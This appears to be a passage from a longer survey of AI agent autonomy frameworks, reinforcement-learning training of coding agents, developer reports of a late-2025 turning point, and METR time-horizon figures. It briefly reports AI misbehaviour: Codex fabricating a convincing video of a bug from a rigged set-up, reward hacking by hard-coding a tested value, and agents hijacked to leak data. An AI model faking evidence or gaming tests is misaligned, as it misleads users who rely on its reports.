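*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by how much of a program's flow the model controls. At the lowest level, the software only displays what the model writes, such as a suggested fix for the faulty invoice function. At the second, called a "router", the model's output selects between paths a programmer has already written, such as running the test or asking the user for more detail. At the third, the model picks a tool and its inputs. At the fourth, called a "multi-step agent", the model also controls what happens next and whether the loop continues. At the top level, the model writes new code and runs it.

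Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. They reviewed product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, then considered how greater autonomy affects values such as accuracy, efficiency and safety. At a low level of autonomy, a model's factual error may lead it to choose the wrong tool. In a multi-step agent, one error can cause others, and in a fully autonomous agent, nothing limits how far the outcome strays from what people wanted. An attacker could also hijack an agent and make it leak confidential information. Some benefits also grow with autonomy, since an agent that needs less guidance can help more, but Mitchell and colleagues think systems that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

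Their review gives good reasons to expect more risk at higher levels, but it doesn't measure how much more. It is also unclear what they count as full autonomy. The text defines it as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", while the table requires only that the model create and run new code. The 2025 Codex does so inside an isolated copy of the user's project, so it meets the table's definition but arguably not the text's. Under the table's definition, their argument rules out ordinary coding agents, including ones that can do little damage.

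Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow more exceptions, but they also reject full autonomy as a goal unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and it reliably does what people intend.

### The user's role

Feng and colleagues define their levels by how much the user is involved, and name each level after the user's role. To show that a developer can choose the level, they describe one agent set up in five ways. The model can operate a computer through its screen and has tools for browsing the web, running code and writing documents. In all five setups, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release.

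1. **Operator.** The user plans and carries out the research. The agent suggests search queries when the user opens a browser, summarises reports on request, and offers code completions when the user starts to analyse data.
2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it, handing over the reading but keeping the data analysis. They work in parallel, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. When the agent meets a paywall, it notifies the user, who tells it to skip the article.
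3. **Consultant.** The agent does the planning and the work, but it asks the user which topics to pursue and checks its references with them. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to edit its work directly.
4. **Approver.** The agent displays its plan without waiting for comments. It stops only when it needs something such as a password, or approval for a decision such as the format of the final report.
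5. **Observer.** The agent delivers a finished report with data analysis and charts. The user can read a log of what it is doing and has an emergency off-switch, but cannot influence it in any other way.

At level 1, a model from 2025 completes code while a person works, as Copilot did in 2021. Feng and colleagues recommend this level when mistakes are costly or when the user wants to learn a skill. Level 4 suits work with many low-stakes decisions, although users may begin to approve requests without reading them.

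The scale doesn't clearly classify agents that plan their own work but ask permission for every action, as many coding agents do by default. These agents resemble level 4 in their planning but level 1 in their need for constant approval. Users may also misunderstand their role. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some people misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, and hesitated to send requests because they couldn't tell how much the agent would do in response.

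### Is autonomy chosen or unlocked?

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, which appears to contradict Morris and colleagues' claim that capability unlocks it, but both groups accept that people can give a capable system little autonomy. Feng and colleagues criticise earlier frameworks for suggesting that powerful models are useful only at high levels of autonomy. Morris and colleagues had already written that growing capabilities "unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them", giving the example of driving lessons, which would still require an ordinary car even if fully self-driving ones were everywhere.

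Feng and colleagues think a weak system with a lot of autonomy can work for simple, well-defined tasks. Such a system is possible for harder tasks too, but not much use. AutoGPT, for example, chose its own tools and steps but failed nearly all of GAIA's questions. This doesn't refute Morris and colleagues, because by "unlock" they mean that people can deploy a system successfully, not merely switch it on.

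The research example does not refute them either, because it describes what a developer could build, and Feng and colleagues did not test how good the report would be at each level. With a weak model, the level 1 version might still suggest useful searches, while the level 5 version might deliver a long report full of invented references. Feng and colleagues warn that small errors can build up when no user intervenes. Both claims can be true if developers choose the level of autonomy and the model's ability determines which choices are worthwhile.

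The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy also depends on capability. An evaluator first runs the agent without help and rates it level 5 if it reaches a set score. If it fails, the evaluator tries again with approvals, then with advice, and so on until it passes. This finds the least help the agent needs, which will usually fall as models improve. Replacing the model with a better one could therefore raise the rating from 3 to 5 without any change to the agent's design. But by Feng and colleagues' own definition, an agent that has to ask permission should rank low even if it could pass alone.

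*Separating Capability from Permission*, by a team at the oil company ExxonMobil, rates capability and permitted autonomy separately, each from 1 to 5. The capability rating sets an upper limit on permitted autonomy, and the organisation chooses a level at or below that limit according to the risk. The paper describes two systems that the company uses this way.

The first system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Its capability rating is 4, because it can break a request such as "find and fix data gaps" into steps and carry them out. The company permits only level 3, with a person supervising, because unsupervised repairs could corrupt other data. The company allows the system to act because staff can check the results against reliable records and undo the repairs.

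The second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It has a capability rating of 3 but is only allowed to advise, which is level 2. Its conclusions are hard to check against an independent record, and wrongly sized equipment is hard to replace once it is down a well. The company set the autonomy of both systems one level below what it judged technically feasible.

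But a single limit for a whole system is too crude. The ExxonMobil framework restricts the least capable systems to the lowest permission, yet it also lets a less capable system have "greater freedom within a tightly constrained scope". These statements are more consistent if the limit applies to each task separately. Morris and colleagues allow for this, noting that a general system with uneven abilities may unlock more autonomy for the tasks it does best.

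*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) gives an example of the opposite combination. It adapts the driving levels to measure how far an agent makes decisions independently of a human teammate. A grammar checker is often better at grammar than its user, but it is at level 1 because it only suggests corrections. Many checkers now correct mistakes without asking, as Mirsky also points out, although that hardly fits the definition of level 1. A developer only had to change how the program applied its corrections, without improving its grammar.

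### Whether one ladder is enough

An ordered scale makes sense when it measures one thing. For example, a car that needs a driver to watch the road is less autonomous than one that doesn't. A single number causes problems when it has to cover several things that vary separately.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four scales instead of one. Their autonomy scale closely follows the driving levels. Efficacy measures how much a system can affect its surroundings and how consequential those surroundings are, goal complexity measures how well it can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality measures the range of tasks it can do. They rated four systems, each from 0 to 5:

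| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy score, although AlphaGo can affect nothing outside a game. Waymo's car scores higher than ChatGPT on three of the four scales and lower on the fourth. One system ranks above another without dispute only if it scores at least as high on every scale, which is true of only three of the six possible pairs. Ranking the other pairs would require deciding how many points of autonomy a point of generality is worth.

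Cihon and colleagues found similar conflicts between different attributes of autonomy. Three researchers inspected the source code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for making agents. They rated each application's autonomy as low, middle or high on five attributes, including what actions it could take and how often it consulted a person. GPT-Academic was rated high for its actions, its access to the computer and the internet, and how freely its agents could interact. But it always consulted its user, so its autonomy was rated low for human involvement.

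Cihon and colleagues also disagreed with each other about some ratings. Their agreement was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because developers can add tools that are hard to spot in the code. They were also unsure how to compare an agent that needs approval after every mouse click with one that needs it only after trying several ways to find information.

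Whether an agent has become more autonomous can depend on the scale used. Suppose the programmer with the broken invoice function turns off a coding agent's requests for confirmation. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent becomes more autonomous because the user is less involved. Its level stays the same on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, because the model controls the same parts of the program, and on OpenAI's, because the agent can do the same work.

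A ladder also wrongly suggests that each stage replaces the one below. Morris and colleagues expect people to keep choosing low levels of autonomy, and sometimes no AI at all, for education, enjoyment and safety. Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's Operator, an agent released years after the first chat assistants, at only level 2. The ExxonMobil team expects that, even when more capable systems are available, most real applications will stay within its lowest three levels of permitted autonomy, where people do the work, make the decisions or supervise.

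## Training models to act and the turning points developers reported, 2024–2026

At the end of 2024, agents were still weak, and one explanation was that nobody had properly trained models to act. AI companies were by then developing a way to do this, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts tasks whose results software can check, and it earns a reward when the check passes. A year later, many programmers said agents had suddenly begun to work, usually dating the change to November or December 2025.

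### Rewarding code that passes its tests

The broken invoice function could serve as a training task. One round of training would go like this:

1. The model receives the code and a description of the fault, and writes several fixes, which differ because of the random draw of tokens.
2. A program runs the tests on each fix.
3. A fix earns a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any of them fails.
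4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that successful attempts become more probable and failed ones less so.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek carries out step 4 with an algorithm named GRPO, which judges each attempt against the others at the same task. The strength of the adjustment for attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group of attempts. DeepSeek's first model of this type made 16 attempts per question, according to slides from the university course Stanford CS224R (2026). If 4 of the 16 pass, each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one passes, it gets +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If none passes, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing.

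That last case is a serious problem with hard tasks, as *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, and one later algorithm drops the questions on which no attempt succeeds. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a task has a 15 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. With a 20 percent chance per attempt, that rises to 97 percent. The best model tested when SWE-bench launched in 2023 resolved about 2 percent of its problems, so it would probably have learned very slowly from tasks of that difficulty. Gradual improvement may have brought models to a threshold at which this training became practical.

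A model trained with a reward model like InstructGPT's can learn to exploit the reward model's flaws, which is called reward hacking. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's researchers saying they did without a reward model for this reason. Tests are harder to exploit, but a model could still pass the invoice test by writing a function that always returns the one total the test checks for.

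### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model it had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on AIME, an exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12 percent. In simulated programming contests, o1 ranked in the 89th percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o in the 11th.

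OpenAI found that o1's score on AIME rose smoothly as the company used more computing power to train the model, and as the model used more to produce each answer. Most of this improvement happened before the public could use the model, so someone comparing the two products would see a huge jump.

The gains also varied by task. People preferred the early version of o1 to GPT-4o by a wide margin for coding, mathematics and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. OpenAI didn't explain the difference, but one would expect it if the training had concentrated on problems with checkable answers.

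A version with extra training in programming entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the same rules as human contestants, with 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. As with Copilot's ten tries, extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify the ones that work, which an agent can do by running good tests.

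OpenAI published little about how it trained o1. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025 and described its method. DeepSeek first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to a base model, without human demonstrations of reasoning. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for keeping its reasoning and answer in separate marked sections. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), software checked answers by matching them against a known solution or by running code. As training went on, the model became more accurate and its reasoning grew longer.

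DeepSeek then produced R1 itself in four stages. First, it trained the model on a small set of examples designed by people to set the format of its output. Second, it used reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Third, it had the model write many answers, kept the best, and included them in a further round of training on about 800,000 samples, some unrelated to reasoning. Fourth, it ran more reinforcement learning, this time adding a network that scored answers for helpfulness and safety.

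Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy's explanation that models trained this way "spontaneously develop strategies" that look like reasoning to people, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. It is hard to say whether these strategies are new. Each update can only strengthen something the model has just written, which sounds like eliciting existing abilities. But the updated model writes different attempts, and after thousands of updates it may regularly find solutions that the base model would almost never produce.

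### From written answers to tool calls

Developers can train an agent with the same kind of reward they use for mathematics problems, but each attempt is a whole run of the agent's loop instead of a written answer, and software checks the code at the end. A run of 40 commands may earn a single 1 or 0, which does not show which commands helped. Over many runs, however, useful commands appear more often in successful runs, so training strengthens them more.

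Training on attempts includes the searching, testing and correcting that lead to a fix, which were missing when Jimenez and colleagues trained models on finished fixes. OpenAI trained the 2025 Codex model this way on real coding tasks.

At first, Willison saw little use for reasoning models, which people were demonstrating by having them solve logic puzzles and count the Rs in "strawberry". By the end of 2025 he had concluded that "the real unlock of reasoning was in driving tools". A model that reasons about each tool result can change its plan when something unexpected happens. He found that AI-assisted web search now worked, after years of questionable results, and that models could trace a bug from an error message through many layers of code.

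### Claude Code, Codex and compaction

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) dates the arrival of mass-market coding agents to between November 2024 and May 2025. The code editors Cursor and Windsurf added agent modes first, and GitHub Copilot followed in February 2025. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code on 24 February and the full product on 22 May. OpenAI also released its Codex agent in May, and Google released Gemini CLI in June.

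Claude Code runs in a terminal, the window where programmers type commands, and can make commits, which are saved changes in a project's history. Anthropic mentioned it second in a post about a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rather than announcing it separately. Users can write standing advice, such as how to run the tests, in a file named CLAUDE.md, which the scaffold adds to the prompt. Codex reads a similar file named AGENTS.md (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, *Agentic Much?*, 2026).

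In October 2025 Anthropic added a web version that, like Codex, can work on a task in the background. Willison often started several tasks at once from his phone.

An agent's prompt grows at every step, so long tasks reach the limit on how much text a model can take in. Claude Opus 4.5 had a limit of 200,000 tokens, which an agent adding 2,000 tokens per step would reach after 100 steps. With compaction, the software replaces the history of a session nearing the limit with a shorter version that keeps the most important information. If the shorter version takes up 20,000 tokens, the agent has room for another 90 steps, and the software can repeat the process until the task is done.

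OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November 2025, as its first model trained to work across several context windows in this way, and said it could work coherently over millions of tokens. Willison noted that Claude Code already summarised earlier turns automatically when it ran out of room, which left users unsure how much was new. Training may help a model write better summaries and use them better. If a summary leaves out that a certain fix to the invoice function failed, the agent may well try that fix again.

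### Karpathy changes his mind

Karpathy, a former AI researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, became the best-known convert to coding agents. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents "just don't work" and that people should expect a decade of agents rather than a year. He said the models had no functioning memory and could not reliably handle complex tasks on a computer.

The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that Karpathy went from doing about 80 percent of his coding by hand and 20 percent with agents in November to the reverse in December. He said that Claude and Codex had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence", and called the shift the biggest change to his way of working in about two decades of programming. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents ["basically didn't work before December and basically work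 since"]. His example, reported in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, was a video analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes from a description in plain English. He thought it would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

The reversal was probably less complete than these quotations suggest. Karpathy's criticism in October covered agents for computer work in general, while his praise in December was for coding. He was also having agents do a fifth of his coding in the month after he said they didn't work. Other people evidently found agents useful too, since by 2 December Anthropic was reporting that Claude Code brought in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

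Karpathy still advised programmers to watch agents "like a hawk" when the code mattered. The agents no longer made simple syntax errors, but they built on wrong assumptions without checking them and didn't ask when something was unclear. They sometimes wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do.

### An invisible line, seen afterwards

On 4 January 2026, Willison wrote that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 seemed to mark a moment when incremental improvement "tips across an invisible capability line" and much harder coding problems suddenly become solvable. This is almost a definition of a practical threshold. He dated the moment to November, although GPT-5.2 came out in December.

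Simon Willison did not notice the turning point when he first used Opus 4.5. Anthropic gave him early access, and he spent two days using the model in Claude Code to restructure one of his projects, changing 39 files. The preview expired before he had finished, so he went back to the older Sonnet 4.5 and "kept on working at the same pace" (*Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, 2025). He thought the new model was probably better, but he couldn't show it with the work he had given it, and he had run out of saved tasks that earlier models failed.

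A year later, Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, recalled a clearer change. He wrote that Opus 4.5 was the first model with which Claude Code generally did the right thing by default, and that before it he had to correct the agent too often to rely on it daily. Yet in his review of 2025 he had said he was using the web version of Claude Code almost daily from October. The accounts are compatible if Opus 4.5's advantage appeared only on harder work than he tried that weekend. The difference may also have seemed larger in hindsight.

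Many other programmers told similar stories. Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents, gave the new models projects he thought would take him months and found that they kept doing them correctly. Paul Ford, a writer who used to run a software company, said that Claude Code "suddenly got much better" in November and could now run for a full hour. The news site LeadDev reported that Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, called the November and December releases the tipping point. It added that developers remained split over AI.

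These reports are numerous, but they aren't a survey. Willison collected several of them under a label he had created for the November turning point, so his collection was unlikely to include people who noticed no change. The newsletter Latent Space, which set up a website to gather evidence of the change, admitted that its data was sparse and lacked measurements over time. Some developers also had an interest in reporting a change, including Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and said in December that it had written every line of the 259 sets of changes he contributed in the previous thirty days.

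### A few points on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is an obvious place to look for a jump in the models' ability that autumn. The table combines scores from Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution*, Willison's notes and Trilogy AI's *[News Brief] Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5*.

| Model | Released in 2025 | Problems resolved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 74.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | 77.2% |
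| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 80.9% |

Opus 4.5 scored 3.7 points higher than Sonnet 4.5, or about 18 more problems out of 500. Its failure rate was 19.1 percent, about a sixth lower than Sonnet 4.5's 22.8 percent. The gain is useful, especially in work with many steps, but it doesn't look large enough to mark the point where agents started working.

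Scores had risen faster in the preceding year. Quispe and Xu give 33 percent for GPT-4o in August 2024, 49 percent for Claude 3.5 that October and more than 70 percent for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Percentage-point gains must slow as scores approach 100, so the comparison slightly understates the later models' progress. Even so, the series shows no upward break in November.

SWE-bench Verified may have been too easy by then to separate the best models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max beat Sonnet 4.5 by only 0.7 points on it, but by 58.1 to 42.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of tasks in a terminal. METR's measure of task length, on which Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours, also left more room for differences between models. *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper* mentions another reason for caution, which is that AI companies choose which benchmarks to trust and may cherry-pick them.

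### Holidays, prices and product changes

The new models came out just before the Christmas break. *November Inflection* (2026), a note on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, says the break reinforced the change by giving people who were usually too busy a couple of weeks to try the models. Willison likewise recalls that he and many others spent December experimenting and were ready to use agents for real work in January.

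Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains a hint of this effect. Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that people had returned from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work tasks, and that many new users arriving may also have changed the figures.

A holiday can explain why so many people changed their minds in the same few weeks, but not why they liked what they found. Programmers also had time off in December 2024, when Willison was complaining that agents still hadn't happened. Something had improved by the next December, but we can't tell from the timing of the holiday whether most of the improvement came in November 2025 or earlier that year.

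A price cut is a less obvious possible explanation for these reports. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic cut the price of its most capable class of model from $15 to $5 per million input tokens, and from $75 to $25 per million output tokens. Opus went from costing five times as much as Sonnet 4.5 to costing two-thirds more. Some developers who felt that agents had suddenly improved may have been using the top model regularly for the first time. The price cut would matter less to people on fixed monthly subscriptions, and it can't explain reports about OpenAI's models.

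The scaffold might have changed as well. Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different* also describes a meaningful jump, but calls it odd that the jump seemed to come weeks after Anthropic had added Opus 4.5 to the product. It suggests that a small product change may have produced large gains, "real (or perceived)", but doesn't identify one. METR's comparison of scaffolds, described earlier, makes it unlikely that such a change greatly altered what the agent could do, though it might have affected how the product felt to use.

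Nearly all the people who reported a turning point were programmers, and their work suits agents unusually well. In March 2026, for example, Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used an agent to speed up a piece of the company's software by 53 percent. The agent ran around 120 experiments and could check each one against 974 existing tests. Willison considers a thorough set of tests a "massive unlock" for this kind of work. Few lawyers or event planners have anything similar. Anthropic found that software engineering accounted for almost half of the actions agents took through its public API, while no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Even the apparent exceptions tend to involve code. Chris Ashworth, who was astonished by a lighting design application he built with Claude Code, is a professional programmer as well as the head of a theatre in Baltimore.

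### Developers who chose another date, or none

*An AI Odyssey, Part 4* describes two improvements in coding agents, one in the summer of 2025 and another in December and January. Its author estimates that agents helped with 20 percent of his coding in August and about 60 percent after the second improvement.

The programmer Dan Luu began using agents heavily in the second half of 2025, after an experience he describes in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. He had asked Codex to find the change that introduced a bug. It gave several wrong answers, then produced a convincing video of the bug appearing after one particular change. When Luu tried to reproduce this by hand, he discovered that the video came from an artificial set-up designed to fake the result. The next change Codex named was the right one. The exercise had still saved him a great deal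 of time, so he started using agents more. His threshold depended on being able to check the agent's answers with less effort than finding them himself, and had little to do with trusting it.

A developer who writes as TheAntipopulist (2025) noticed no turning point. He followed new releases closely, but the models of December 2025 did not feel obviously smarter to him than those of April. He argued that cutting the average number of corrections per feature from five to four would make little difference, whereas a model that consistently needed only one prompt could be trusted the way programmers trust a compiler, whose output they rarely check. He too was describing a threshold, but he thought the models had not yet reached it.

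Some of Quispe and Xu's evidence also points to an earlier date. They followed 2,813 developers who started using Claude Code between April and September 2025 and compared them with others who started later. In the month developers started, the number of programming languages they each worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9, and about half of the increase came from languages they had not used before in the data. Some people may have installed Claude Code because they were about to start a project in an unfamiliar language, so the tool may not have caused the whole increase. But the agents of that summer were apparently already good enough to help many developers do work they would otherwise have avoided.

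### Did usage shift abruptly?

Coding agents leave traces in public projects, such as guidance files and a line in commits naming the agent as co-author. Robbes and colleagues searched for these traces in 128,018 projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and recorded when each project first showed one. They estimated that between 22 and 29 percent of the projects had adopted an agent by February 2026.

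Adoption sped up at the end of February 2025, when Claude Code came out, and again in mid-May, when several companies launched agents. It slowed from September to December, then picked up sharply at the start of 2026. Robbes and colleagues link this last increase to the models released in late 2025. The first two coincided with new products, so faster adoption is not a reliable sign that models have just improved.

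Quispe and Xu showed the size of the increase more clearly by counting the developers who made their first public commit with Claude Code in each period.

| Period | New users | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 11,894 | 3,965 |
| July–September 2025 | 46,700 | 15,567 |
| October–December 2025 | 73,151 | 24,384 |
| January 2026 | 52,215 | 52,215 |

January had more than twice as many new users as an average month in the previous quarter. The largest proportional increase, though, was in the summer of 2025, when the monthly figure almost quadrupled soon after Claude Code's full release. Quarterly averages also would not show a rise within December.

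Claude Code's share of all public commits on GitHub grew quickly over the same winter. Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* reports counts by Paul Kinlan that put it at 0.7 percent in the week of 29 September 2025 and 4.5 percent in the week of 16 March 2026. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) gave a figure of 4 percent on 5 February. According to the data site Amplifying, that was double the share a month earlier. If the counts are comparable, most of the growth came before early February, and the share then rose much more slowly.

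These figures show an abrupt change in use around the new year, while SWE-bench scores were rising by only a few points. The threshold account predicts this combination, but so does the simpler explanation that people had a holiday, heard enthusiastic reports and tried a product whose best model had become much cheaper.

Anthropic's data on existing users looks smoother. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest 0.1 percent of turns lengthened from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, without jumping when new models came out. Anthropic argues that turn lengths would have jumped at those releases if capability alone had driven the increase, and that growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably contributed. However, a better model may also finish the same job faster,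 so an improvement in capability might not show up in this measure.

In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), Robbes and colleagues found traces of agents in 72 percent of projects created after 29 August 2025, when agents had already become popular, compared with 26 percent of older projects. The sample may exaggerate the difference, because new projects can reach its minimum of 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits much sooner with an agent's help, and because many of the new projects are themselves tools for AI agents.

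### Three turning points in twelve months

By November 2026, Willison had added two more turning points to the one he saw in coding agents a year earlier. The second came in June and July 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which the US government took off the market after three days and allowed back on 1 July. He describes "Fable class" models as able to solve a problem by brute force when given a goal and the right tools. He gave two of them access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located the source of an unexplained beep to within about 40 centimetres.

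The third was in September and October, when models became good at 3D modelling and making games. In August, Fable 5 had built him a game that looked right but played badly. Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, did much better with a different game. When he told it to make the game a lot more fun, it spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing the result, which he found deeply entertaining.

Each of these turning points concerns a different use: everyday coding, open-ended problems, and work that requires a sense of what people enjoy. A steadily improving model would become good enough for these uses one after another, so three turning points could occur in a year without three jumps in ability. The drawback of this explanation is that a user with varied interests could find a new turning point after almost any release.

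November 2025 looks modest in a chart of Willison's own work. In July 2026 he looked up how many lines of code were added each week to Datasette, his main open-source project. The peak in late 2025 was 14,638 lines, slightly below the 15,998 he had reached in early 2018, before language models could help. The highest peak, 37,022 lines, came in mid-2026 with Fable 5 and other new models. Lines of code are a crude measure of useful work, but they suggest that the later models affected his output more.

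Willison could not decide whether Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, was a fourth turning point or "just another incremental improvement". In three weeks he had used it to publish eight new versions of his software and work through problems he had put off for years. He had not recognised Opus 4.5 as a turning point after his first weekend with it.

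## Measured task length from GPT-2 to the models of late 2026

METR's time horizon is the one measure that spans all three stages. GAIA, WebArena and SWE-bench began only in 2023, and most programmers' reports about agents date from 2025 or later, but METR has figures for GPT-2, which could only continue text, and for many of the leading models since. Each figure is a task length, measured by the time a skilled human needs, so they all fit on one chart.

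### From timed tasks to a single number

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on each task after asking them to finish as fast as they can. When several succeed, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so one hour and four hours give two hours. Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious passes for reward hacking.

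The tasks range from ones that take a person about a second to ones that take more than 20 hours. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. METR (2026) gives the formula in a note on its modelling assumptions. Slightly rearranged, it is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon, the length at which the model should succeed four times in five, is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

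Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.6. Its chance of success on this curve is 93% for a ten-minute task, 81% for a one-hour task, 66% for a four-hour task and 40% for a 24-hour task. Success declines gradually with task length, with no sudden drop at 12 hours.

### What a five-hour horizon does not mean

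The hours in a model's horizon describe how long a person would take. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete, so a model with a five-hour horizon does not necessarily work alone for five hours. The 50 percent is a success rate across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of just over two hours when METR first measured it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

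METR's professionals are also new to each task. An employee who already knows the project would often be faster, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

The figures mostly describe software work. Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the original paper, writes in a note for METR (2026) on the measure's limitations that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by looking at its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even within software research, internal data from OpenAI and Google imply far shorter horizons than the benchmark does.

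### The figures from 2019 to 2026

METR has changed its tasks over time. Version 1.0 of the suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks, and version 1.1, from January 2026, has 228. METR introduced a further set of harder tasks in November 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Task suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | under 1 second | 1.0 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.0 |
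| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 6 minutes | 57 seconds | 1.1 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 19 minutes | 3 minutes | 1.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 38 minutes | 6 minutes | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 10 minutes | 1.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 24 minutes | 1.1 |
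| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 32 minutes | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 42 minutes | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes | 1.1, corrected |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | 1.1, corrected |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 hours 18 minutes | – | 1.1, corrected |
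| Best public models | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours | – | New, harder tasks |

The first three models have only version 1.0 figures. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, retesting them would have required significant changes to the scaffold.

The word "corrected" refers to METR's 3 March 2026 fix to its fitting procedure, which had made every curve slightly too shallow. The fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 percent and older models' by less. The figures for Opus 4.5 and earlier models predate the fix. If Opus 4.5 lost the full 20 percent, its horizon would be about 4 hours 16 minutes.

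These changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the figures. METR's 95 percent interval runs from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes for Opus 4.5, and from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR calls any reading above 16 hours on the version 1.1 suite unreliable.

### Chat, reasoning models and November 2025

Measured task length did not jump when ChatGPT arrived. GPT-3.5, the series behind it, was below the trend, having taken 22 months to improve fourfold on GPT-3. GPT-4 followed a year later with a horizon of about five minutes on the version 1.0 suite. This was nine times GPT-3.5's horizon, while the long-run trend would have produced slightly less than a fourfold rise. The larger gain made up for the earlier shortfall, so the doubling time from GPT-3 to GPT-4 averaged 6.6 months, close to the average for the whole period.

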